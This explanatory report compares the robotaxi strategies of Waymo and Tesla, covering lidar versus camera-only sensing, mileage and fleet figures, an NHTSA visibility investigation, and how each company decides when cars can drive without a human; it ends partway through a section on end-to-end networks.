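# Waymo versus Tesla on lidar, cameras and the route to driverless cars

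## The two companies and what each has put on the road

Waymo and Tesla both run self-driving taxis (robotaxis) in American cities, but they disagree about how to build them. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, equips each car with cameras, radar and lidar, and designs it to operate without a driver. Tesla relies on cameras alone and develops its robotaxi from the driver assistance it sells to customers. In August 2026 Waymo called the attempt to develop driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo named no company, but Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, interpreted the remark as aimed at Tesla. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has criticized Waymo's approach more bluntly since 2019.

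### Sensors, levels and boundaries

A camera records colour and fine detail, such as a red traffic light or the words on a sign, but a single image doesn't directly measure distance, so software has to estimate it. Radar sends out radio waves and uses their echoes to measure an object's distance and the speed at which it approaches or recedes, but the resulting picture is coarse. Lidar fires short pulses of laser light and times their return. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled to something 30 metres away and back. Many such pulses, fired in all directions, produce a three-dimensional map of the surfaces around the car.

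The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and two of these levels are central to this dispute. At Level 2 the system steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road and remains responsible. A car that can drive for hours without a mistake is still Level 2 if the human remains responsible. Tesla's system for customer cars, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Level 2 despite its name. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within set conditions, and if something goes wrong it brings the car to a safe stop without human help. A taxi with nobody in the driver's seat has to work at Level 4.

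One of the "set conditions" is usually a geofence, the mapped boundary within which the service may drive. Waymo's geofences cover only part of each city, as critics are keen to point out, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026). They vary widely in size. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 900 square kilometres in Phoenix and 130 in Dallas.

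Waymo and Tesla both publish how many miles their cars drive without a safety monitor, a company employee who rides in the car and can stop it or take over. Waymo calls these miles "rider-only" and Tesla calls them "unsupervised". In this report, "driverless miles" refers to both.

### Waymo since 2009

Waymo began in 2009 as a project inside Google. It opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. According to EVMagz, it reached San Francisco in 2024, followed by Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and, in January 2026, Miami. It then expanded to Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando at the same time.

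Waymo opens each city in stages. In July 2026 it began driverless operation in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, carrying only its own employees (Quartz, 2026). On 1 September it admitted the first members of the public in all of those cities except Las Vegas, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). These first riders come from a list of people who have signed up, and later anyone with the app can order a car. In Houston, Waymo carried more than 100,000 people from its list before it opened the service to everyone (Waymo, 2026).

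By the end of October, Waymo served 15 US cities and listed 15 more as "up next", according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. It had grown quickly, but more slowly than it planned. In February, when it served six metropolitan areas, Waymo said it would enter more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. By late October it had added nine.

The fleet has also grown, from over 2,500 cars in March, according to the electric-car news site Electrek (2026), to about 4,000 by October. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, adds an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Waymo would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks to meet that goal, after adding roughly 1,500 cars in the previous seven months.

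Waymo's own firmest national figure for rides is more than 400,000 a week in February 2026, after 15 million in the whole of 2025. A press report from September, Internet Info Agency's *Waymo Launches Paid Autonomous Ride Service in Three Cities* (2026), gives a figure of over 500,000 a week. State regulator's data provide a partial check. Using them, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. If the national figure were exactly 500,000, California would account for about 70% of Waymo's rides with only a little more than half of its cars (by Bloomberg's estimates), so the true total is probably somewhat higher. It would have to be much higher to meet the forecast of Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, who said early in the year that the company was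 on track for a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Hubbard also found that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger, so total mileage can overstate the size of a taxi service.

All this costs far more than it earns. Alphabet does not report Waymo's accounts separately, but Other Bets, the division that contains it, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Outside money covers part of the shortfall. In February, Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced a $16 billion investment round at a valuation of $126 billion, and in October the company took out its first large loan, for $5 billion.

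### Tesla's road from driver assistance

Tesla, unlike Waymo, came to robotaxis as a maker of cars that people drive themselves. At an event for investors in April 2019, Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and said that anyone relying on it was "doomed". He thought the sensors were expensive and unnecessary. Tesla's cars at that time carried cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors, which detect nearby objects by the echo of a sound pulse and mostly help with parking. Tesla began to leave out the radar in 2021 and the ultrasonic sensors in 2022, which left only the cameras.

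Musk has also repeatedly set dates for full autonomy and missed them. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but Tesla did not make the trip. At the 2019 event he promised more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla had none that year, and a million robotaxis is now one of the targets in the pay package shareholders approved for him in November 2025. In July 2025 he expected to offer autonomous rides to about half of the US population by the end of the year. When the year ended, Tesla had not yet given the public a robotaxi ride without an employee on board.

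The pattern has continued with FSD abroad. In January 2026 Musk forecast approval in Europe and China for the following month. *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026) reports that at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, he was hoping for both by the end of the year. Tesla has changed the product's Chinese name to one that means "Tesla Assisted Driving", a fair description of a Level 2 system. Tesla has 1.7 million paying FSD users worldwide.

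Readers have good reason to doubt Tesla's predicted dates. But missed dates are poor evidence about whether the technology works, because a late service may still arrive. Tesla's robotaxi service started in 2025, five years late.

Tesla's service started in Austin on 22 June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Ys, the same car Tesla sells to the public. A safety monitor sat in the front seat of each car and, according to Electrek, kept a finger on a kill switch. By the autumn the cars had covered 250,000 miles with monitors on board.

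In January 2026 Musk announced the first rides without a monitor, but Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, recounts that Tesla at first only moved the employees into a car that followed the taxi. Tesla later removed that car but kept the option of occasional remote control. In March, Electrek found that Tesla was still running only one taxi without a monitor on board at a time, in a small part of its Austin area.

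Tesla reported 380,000 driverless miles on its 22 July earnings call, according to Compton (2026) in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. On 3 September, at an event in Austin for the Cybercab, the company announced that the total had reached a million, as James (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. The Cybercab, which began commercial service the same day, is a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, so a monitor on board could not take over the driving. Musk told the shareholder meeting that Tesla's staff move a Cybercab remotely when it gets stuck.

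By that meeting the robotaxi service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida. Cybercabs were running in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla had scheduled their Miami start for 10 December. Musk named Las Vegas and Arizona as the next markets. Tesla's choice of states is partly due to their laws. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Texas and Florida restrict autonomous vehicles less than other states do.

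The size of Tesla's fleet is less certain. Robotaxi Tracker, a community project that compiles public and crowd-sourced data, counts more than 1,300 vehicles. Tesla says it has more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas alone, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Either the Cybercab already makes up most of the fleet, or many of those cars are not yet carrying passengers. In either case, Tesla has grown from a dozen robotaxis a year and a half ago to about a third as many as Waymo.

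### Who is ahead

In October 2026, Musk wrote on the social network X that "it was never a real contest" between Tesla and Waymo in Austin. He was replying to a user who suggested that the battle for the city might be over, after a chart made from Robotaxi Tracker's data showed Tesla ahead of Waymo in driverless miles there.

The Tesla figure in the chart was real. Tesla reported 438,000 miles in Austin with no safety monitor aboard in the week that ended on 18 October, 30% more than the week before. The chart compared this with about 406,000 miles for Waymo. But Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, showed that the comparison was uneven. Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, so its figure was a weekly average for April to June, while Tesla's was for its best week so far.

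Austin is also the city where the comparison most favors Tesla. Tesla started there, and Waymo drove only about a tenth of its miles there. Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.90 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter, about seven times the 558,000 Tesla drove in its best week. Waymo drove more each week in each of Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area than Tesla did in all its cities combined. The Austin figures do show that Tesla, which was far from this level in March, can now run a driverless service in one city at roughly the volume Waymo had there a few months earlier.

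The two companies' running totals are further apart. Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June. Fraga (2026) reports in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that it had passed 300 million by late October, which fits its weekly pace.

On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari could not tell from the announcement whether this included miles with a safety monitor on board, or even test driving from before the paid service began. The difference could be large, since only 380,000 of Tesla's 2.4 million paid robotaxi miles were driverless as of mid-2026, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Miles* (2026). 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese account of the shareholder meeting, describes the 10 million miles as driverless, citing Tesla's robotaxi safety report.

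On that reading, Tesla would have gone from one million driverless miles on 3 September to 10 million by 2 December. Even if it had matched its record of 558,000 miles in every week up to 18 October, it would have had only about 4.6 million by then. It would have needed at least 840,000 a week after that, about 50% more than its record. This is possible for a service that had just grown by 30% in a week in its main city. It would also mean that Waymo's lead in weekly miles had shrunk well below seven to one, unless Waymo grew as quickly over the same weeks. Waymo's figures for the autumn are not due until early 2027.

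## What each sensor adds, and whether cameras are enough

Before a car can decide to brake, it has to work out what objects are ahead, how far away they are and how they are moving. Waymo and Tesla both leave most of this to neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules, but they disagree about what sensor data those networks need.

### How each sensor works, and where it fails

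Distance is hard to judge with cameras. One way for software to estimate it is to compare the views from two cameras set slightly apart, since a near object shifts more between the two images than a far one. If an object 50 metres away shifts by 8 pixels, misjudging the shift by half a pixel may put the object at 53 metres. At 100 metres the shift is only 4 pixels, and the same mistake puts the object at 114 metres, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the error.

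Software can also estimate distance by comparing successive images as the car moves, and by learning how large a truck usually looks from a given distance. But comparing images takes time, as Miller points out in *Seeing Like a Sedan*. If a car comes over a hill and there is a stopped vehicle on the other side, lidar measures the distance at once, while cameras may need several frames. The delay is short, though, because at 30 frames a second, five frames take a sixth of a second, and a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers less than five metres in that time.

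Darkness is a bigger problem, because a camera depends on light from elsewhere and on contrast between an object and its background. In October 2026 Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 pm to 11 pm. Musk said it did not run later because Tesla was trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). When the service opened in June 2025, with safety monitors, it took requests until midnight. Low sun can also wash out a camera's image, and dirt on the lens can block it.

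Lidar supplies its own light, so it works as well at midnight as at noon. It can't read text or colours. Rain, snow, fog and dust scatter its pulses, a weakness that Musk often raises and Miller also describes. How much this matters depends on how dense they are. Thin dust reflects part of a pulse and lets the rest through, and many lidars can record more than one echo from each pulse, so they may still detect a pedestrian behind the dust.

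Radar's radio waves are a few millimetres long and pass through fog, rain and dust with little loss. Radar also measures speed directly, because waves that bounce off an approaching object return at a slightly higher frequency (the Doppler effect). At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, an object closing at 30 metres per second raises the frequency by about 15 kilohertz. Radar's picture is coarse, so older units in particular can confuse a stopped car with a bridge or a metal sign beyond it, which can cause needless braking.

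### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla's engineers base their case for cameras on the fact that people drive by sight. At Tesla's 2019 investor event, Andrej Karpathy, then its senior director of AI, told the audience they had all driven there without shooting lasers out of their eyes. Signs, traffic lights and lane markings are also made to be seen. Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads Tesla's AI team, went further on 29 January 2026, saying in a clip quoted by Finviz, "The self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem." On this view, the cameras already capture enough information, and the difficulty is in extracting it.

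The best support for this is an example from the same talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026), of a Tesla on FSD following a car that was about to skid into a barrier. The Tesla began to brake before the other car had hit anything. According to Elluswamy, the car ahead was turning more sharply than a lane change requires, which suggested that it might crash and end up in the Tesla's path. Lidar would have measured the other car's position more precisely, but the hard part was predicting what that car would do next. If most serious crashes are like this one, better software will prevent more of them than better sensors will.

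Musk's second argument is that extra sensors can do harm. In August 2025 Uber's chief executive said that combining cameras, radar and lidar was probably the right solution, as Teslarati reported. Musk replied on X that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention", meaning that when they disagree with the cameras, it is unclear which the car should follow. In the same post, reproduced in full in Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025), he said this was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. That was wrong, since Waymo was already carrying employees on freeways with nobody at the wheel.

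Musk's earlier position was narrower. In private messages from 2021, which Electrek published, he wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but said no such radar existed. He thought ordinary radar added more noise than information. A significant number of Tesla's engineers had warned him against removing radar, according to a Washington Post report summarized in InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. High-resolution radar is now common, and Waymo's cars carry six units. Musk's 2021 reasoning would therefore support trying radar again.

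The third argument is that cameras are cheap enough for Tesla to put on every car it sells, so it can build far more cars that might one day drive themselves.

Critics reply that cameras don't match human eyes. John Krafcik, a former chief executive of Waymo, says that human vision is far more capable than a Tesla's and that FSD has a "bad case of myopia", according to Electrek (2026). Miller adds that eyes have separate cells for dim light, and that drivers also use hearing and their sense of motion. But Elluswamy said that Tesla's network also takes in sound and the car's own speed and steering, and its eight cameras cover all directions at once without getting tired. Human drivers prove that sight can be enough for driving at a human level, but not that today's cameras and computers can match them or that matching them would be good enough.

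### Waymo's case for three kinds of sensor

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's other co-chief executive, accepts much of the human-vision argument. In a talk covered by Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), he called cameras alone "a very reasonable way to go" for a company that wants to build driver assistance or roughly match a human driver. But he argued that for a car much safer than a human driver, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

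The claim is about the later stages of development. Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.99% is four. Dolgov said that each extra nine takes about ten times as much work as the one before. A camera-only system might improve quickly at first, because most early mistakes are software failures that more training can fix. Eventually the remaining mistakes would involve hazards that barely appear in the image, and more training would do little to fix them.

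Dolgov illustrated this with recordings from Waymo's cars. In a Phoenix dust storm, the camera image showed almost nothing, while lidar clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside. In another clip, children chased dogs across an unlit street at night. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard engineering, had shown similar videos at a conference in August 2025. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) describes lidar detecting people about to step into the road whom the cameras had missed.

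These clips show that lidar detects some hazards that cameras miss, but not how common those hazards are, since Waymo chose the examples. In a dust storm, a camera-only car could also slow down or pull over, as a careful person would, giving up some availability to stay safe. Waymo's cars sometimes do the same. Miller describes one that met dense fog in San Francisco, stopped in a safe place and suspended the trip. To stop in time, however, a car has to recognize that it can no longer see well enough.

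Later in August 2026 Thirumalai set out ten lessons from Waymo's driving, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The first is that several kinds of sensor are indispensable. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* presents the company's mileage as clear proof that cameras are not enough, which overstates the evidence. Waymo drove those miles with all three sensors, so they are good evidence that the combination works, but the mileage includes no camera-only service for comparison.

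### What a second sensor is worth

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates what the two sides are arguing about. Suppose cameras miss 1 hazard in 10,000 and lidar misses 1 in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same hazard is 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10 million. Adding lidar would then make the car a thousand times less likely to miss a hazard entirely, even though lidar alone misses ten times as many hazards as the cameras.

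In practice, cameras and lidar sometimes miss a hazard for the same reason. Miller describes a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles in which dust from the vehicle in front could obscure both. If 1% of camera misses have a cause that also blinds lidar, both sensors fail for that reason once in a million hazards. The other 99% still add about one joint failure in 10 million. In total, both sensors fail about once in 910,000 hazards, eleven times as often as the first calculation suggested but still about 90 times less often than cameras alone. Radar helps because dust barely affects it. If radar missed 1 hazard in 100 for unrelated reasons, all three would fail on about one hazard in 91 million.

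These gains depend on the car braking whenever any one sensor raises an alarm, and Musk's objection is strong here. If cameras and lidar each raise one false alarm every 1,000 miles, a car that acts on either will brake needlessly about twice every 1,000 miles. At Waymo's 3.9 million miles a week, that would mean about 7,800 needless stops or slowdowns, instead of 3,900 with one sensor. Needless braking is unpleasant for passengers and can cause the car behind to hit the taxi.

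The car could instead brake only when both sensors detect a hazard. False alarms would almost disappear, but the car would miss any hazard that either sensor missed. It would miss about 11 hazards in 10,000, eleven times as many as with cameras alone. Under that rule, adding lidar would make the car more dangerous, as Musk claims.

Sensor fusion avoids both rules by weighting each reading according to how reliable it is at that moment. For distance, the standard method weights each reading by one divided by the square of its typical error. If a camera puts a stopped car at 60 metres with a typical error of 4 metres, and radar puts it at 50 metres with an error of 2, the radar reading gets four times the weight. The combined estimate is 52 metres, with a typical error of 1.8 metres, smaller than either sensor's own. A Kalman filter repeats this kind of weighting as new readings arrive.

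The same reasoning applies to whether an object is there at all. Suppose lidar detections of a certain kind are right half the time, and lidar makes one where the cameras show nothing. On a clear day the cameras would miss only 1 real hazard in 10,000, so the lidar is very likely wrong and the car can carry on. In a dust storm the cameras would show nothing whether or not the hazard was real, so the chance of a hazard is still one in two and the car should brake. So neither sensor always "wins", and the answer to Musk's question depends on the conditions.

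Waymo's cars do this with learned networks. Each kind of sensor has its own encoder, a network that converts raw readings into a form the rest of the system can use. The system then merges the results into one view of the scene. This is what Dolgov meant when he said the sensors are "not backups to each other". Fusion can still go wrong if the system misjudges how reliable a sensor is, and Electrek, a frequent critic of Musk, accepts that badly fused data adds noise. But Waymo appears to have managed this engineering problem well enough to run a large service, so sensor disagreement is a weak reason to rule out lidar.

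### The investigation of FSD in glare, fog and dust

The most detailed public evidence about the limits of Tesla's cameras comes from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. In four of the reported crashes, a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of these crashes killed a pedestrian in Arizona in November 2023. NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 2,410,002 cars on 17 October 2024, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

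By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one and one that injured someone. Its main concern was the software that is supposed to notice when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that in the crashes reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In some, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA thought there might be more such crashes, because limitations in Tesla's data made them hard to identify consistently.

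Tesla began developing an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 Tesla announced "direct photon counting", a change in how it processes camera data that it said eliminates the effect of glare. Nearly a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update to the warning software or which cars had it.

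On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage before either a recall or a decision to close the case. The case now covers 3,203,754 cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. On 2 July the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests, with responses due by 12 August. The letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), shows that Tesla had earlier handed over an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that the document "almost certainly" shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess, but the contents are not public. The investigation appears to be still open in December 2026, with no recall.

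Two of the requests concern how Tesla balances missed hazards against false alarms. NHTSA asked why Tesla changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made FSD miss more real problems. A camera-only car therefore faces the same compromise that Musk attributes to extra sensors. Tesla has to decide how much doubt about an image should make the car brake or alert the driver, and the car has no second kind of sensor to resolve that doubt.

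Nine known crashes are few for a system that has driven billions of miles, and the investigation doesn't compare FSD with human drivers in the same conditions. It also concerns a Level 2 system, in which an attentive driver might have prevented the crash. But the warning failures are more worrying for Tesla's driverless service than the small number of crashes suggests, because a robotaxi has no driver to warn. If software similar to FSD's fails to detect that the cameras are blinded, the car won't register that it needs to stop.

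### Sensor counts and costs

Waymo presented its sixth-generation system in August 2024. It had cut the number of sensors from 40 to 23, mostly by removing cameras.

| | Cameras | Lidars | Radars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, fifth generation | 29 | 5 | 6 |
| Waymo, sixth generation | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| Tesla | about 8 | 0 | 0 |

NHTSA's 2026 findings describe FSD as relying exclusively on cameras, which contradicts Miller's claim that Tesla brought a high-resolution radar back into its driving software in late 2023.

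Neither company publishes a full price for its sensors. Miller estimates that in 2019 a Waymo car may have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, compared with perhaps $2,000 for a Tesla. Lidar has become far cheaper. An early model for cars cost about $75,000 in 2007, and by 2020 the same manufacturer offered simpler units for around $500 each in bulk. Waymo builds its own lidar, so these prices are only a rough guide to its costs. Dolgov says that each generation of Waymo's hardware has cost drastically less than the one before, and that today's prices are therefore a poor reason to reject lidar.

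Electrek has heard that Waymo is close to a total of about $60,000 for the vehicle and all its equipment, roughly $20,000 more than Tesla's. This is the most recent figure for a whole car, but it is hearsay. For a taxi that drives 200,000 miles in its lifetime, the difference would be 10 cents a mile. For Waymo's planned 20,000 cars, it would be $400 million, about a fifth of the Other Bets division's latest quarterly loss. Waymo can probably afford that, but Tesla's ambitions are larger, and for a million cars the same difference would be $20 billion. Tesla would also find it hard to add $20,000 to the price of a family car whose owner still has to watch the road.

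## How each company gets from a supervised car to an empty driver's seat

Each company has to decide when its cars can drive without a human, whatever sensors they carry. Waymo has published most of the procedure it uses to decide, but not the thresholds its cars must meet. Tesla's public figures mostly cover what happened after it removed the human.

### Waymo's release procedure

Waymo starts in a new area by building a high-definition map, a detailed record of the lanes, signs and traffic lights. Employees then sit at the wheel while the software drives. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) explains that these employees watch the road and take over if they see danger, but do not otherwise steer or plan the route. Waymo chooses people with good driving records, trains them in defensive driving and monitors them for drowsiness.

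Severe crashes are too rare for road testing alone to show whether a car is safe enough to drive itself. Schwall and colleagues considered even 6.1 million test miles, more than 500 years of driving for an average American, too few to measure how often such crashes happen. Waymo therefore also drives tens of billions of miles in simulation. The simplest simulations replay a recording, so the other cars repeat what they did on the road. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the car behind doesn't react and hits it. In Waymo's "closed-loop" simulations, the surrounding traffic reacts. A separate AI system, the Critic, looks for poor driving in both simulated and real trips, and Waymo uses what it finds to retrain and retest the software.

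Waymo then judges each release by the methods set out in its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) defines "safe enough" as the "absence of unreasonable risk". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable if society would not accept it in that context. A safety case can therefore be valid even if some crashes occur.

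To apply this definition, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and the harm that could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its test |
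| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a model such as an attentive, unimpaired driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
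| High-severity assessment | Situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Each software bug, judged by its worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks on time |
| Field safety | Problems in cars already on the road |

The owner of each criterion reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets in advance. It can approve a release with limits, such as a cap on the fleet's total mileage, a smaller share of miles for a city that Waymo knows less well, or a gradual rollout. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but a single event has blocked a whole deployment.

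After approval come the driverless rides, first for employees and then for the public.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes its account of the process as more detailed than any other self-driving company had published, but outsiders still can't check the result. Waymo has not published all its targets, so outsiders can see what it measures but not what score it requires. The final judgement is qualitative, and everyone who takes part in it works for Waymo, but the people who write the safety case are separate from those who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. The procedure also doesn't catch every problem. In March 2026 a Waymo in Houston tried to enter a carpool lane in the wrong direction, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

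### Tesla's release procedure

Tesla starts by selling cars with FSD, its Level 2 system. It uses data from customers' driving to train an end-to-end network, which turns camera images directly into driving commands. A modified version of FSD then drives the robotaxis, at first with a safety monitor on board. Tesla removes the monitors and widens the geofence as it gains confidence.

Tesla took more than a year to remove the safety monitors in Austin. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without them.

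Tesla has released two main pieces of evidence on its driverless safety record. In July its AI chief said there had been "zero notable incidents" in the first 380,000 driverless miles, as Compton reported. Tesla's later robotaxi safety report, summarized by 新浪汽车, covers 22 January to 18 October and lists no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. The injury figure conflicts with federal crash reports analysed by Brad Munchen in Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026).

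Both results come from after Tesla removed the monitors, and neither shows what the software had to achieve first, who made the decision or what would make Tesla put the monitors back. "Notable" is also vague, since Tesla had by then reported driverless crashes to the regulator. Even a perfect record over 380,000 miles would prove little about serious crashes, because a fleet that averaged one every 127,000 miles would still have about a 5% chance of driving that far without one.

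Tesla's taxis also drove fewer supervised miles for each driverless mile than Waymo's did in its early Phoenix service. By mid-2026, Tesla's taxis had driven about five paid miles with monitors for every mile without. The Phoenix data in Schwall and colleagues' study include 6.1 million supervised miles from 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and most of 2020, a ratio of more than 90 to one. But Tesla could also draw on billions of miles that customers had driven with FSD, so the comparison depends on how useful those miles were.

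### Whether a supervising human hides the failures

Waymo thinks supervised miles are worth much less than they seem. Its "false summit" argument is that a human in the car corrects the software's mistakes. If the driver takes over a second before a crash, the mistake doesn't appear in the crash count.

Schwall and colleagues' study is the best evidence of how large this effect can be. Whenever a test driver in the Phoenix area took over, Waymo simulated what the same version of the software would have done if left in control. If the simulated car's path crossed that of another road user, Waymo ran the scene again with a model of how that person would have braked or swerved. In these simulations, more than 99.9% of the takeovers had not prevented any contact.

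Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts with other road users or objects, some of them trivial, and the simulations added 27 that the test drivers had prevented. The drivers had also made two of the real collisions milder, so they changed the outcome of 29 of the 47 events, or 62%. One real collision happened in a car with nobody at the wheel. Excluding that collision, the supervised cars had a contact about every 320,000 miles. The software alone would have had one about every 130,000 miles, so supervision made it look about 2.4 times as safe as it was.

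In four of the simulated collisions, a Waymo was slowing to turn right when another car tried to pass it on the right. The test driver took over each time. In the simulation without the takeover, the Waymo turned and the two cars collided.

Waymo conducted the study itself, on 2019 software, and calls such simulations "informative, but not definitive". It expected none of the 47 events to cause severe injuries. Waymo's test drivers were selected and trained for the job, so a typical Tesla owner may prevent fewer crashes than they did.

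The study strongly supports one part of Waymo's argument, that a good crash record under supervision is weak evidence of how the software would drive alone. Companies can still learn from supervised driving. Waymo found these failures by studying takeovers, and Tesla can study its customers' takeovers too. But the simulations covered only a few seconds after each takeover, so they could not show whether a car would have blocked a junction for ten minutes or how it would have responded to a police officer who came to move it. A company has to run driverless cars to learn that, and both companies now do.

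Tesla's answer is that its customers encounter rare events far more often than any taxi fleet could. If each of the 1.7 million paying FSD users drove 200 miles a week with it, together they would cover 340 million miles a week. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would occur 34 times a week in Tesla's fleet, but only about once every two and a half weeks in Waymo's. This is an advantage for training, provided that Tesla can pick these events out of the data and work out what the car should have done.

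### Maps, geofences and driving anywhere

Tesla's supporters also expect a system trained on so much varied driving to work anywhere, without a detailed map of each city. Lambert wrote in August that this would let Tesla overtake Waymo quickly, but saw no clear evidence that it was happening.

Waymo calls its maps a "prior", meaning an expectation that the sensors can confirm or correct. If rain hides the paint at a junction, the map still shows where the lanes run. The car can also use more of its computing power on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. But Waymo has to map a city before it opens there and keep the map current, although AI now does much of the updating.

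Tesla also keeps its driverless cars inside geofences and is still expanding the service city by city, so it has not shown that they can drive anywhere. The geofences don't prove that the software would fail elsewhere. A taxi company also has to arrange cleaning, charging and permission in each place, and a boundary is a sensible way to limit risk. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities with different rainfall, where the same software may face different risks.

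Selling the Cybercab to individuals could be a better test. In November Tesla began inviting customers to buy one for personal use, from $29,990 plus $299 a month for the self-driving subscription, and Musk planned to sell a few in December, according to 刘. Owners will want to travel beyond a taxi zone, and without a steering wheel they can't take over in places where the car can't drive itself.

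### One network, or a network with a checker

The argument for an end-to-end network is that engineers can't foresee every detail that matters. If one program detects cars and another plans the route, someone has to decide what the first passes to the second. The detection program might pass on another car's position and speed but leave out that its driver is looking at a phone. A single network can learn which details to use, and more data can improve the whole network at once.

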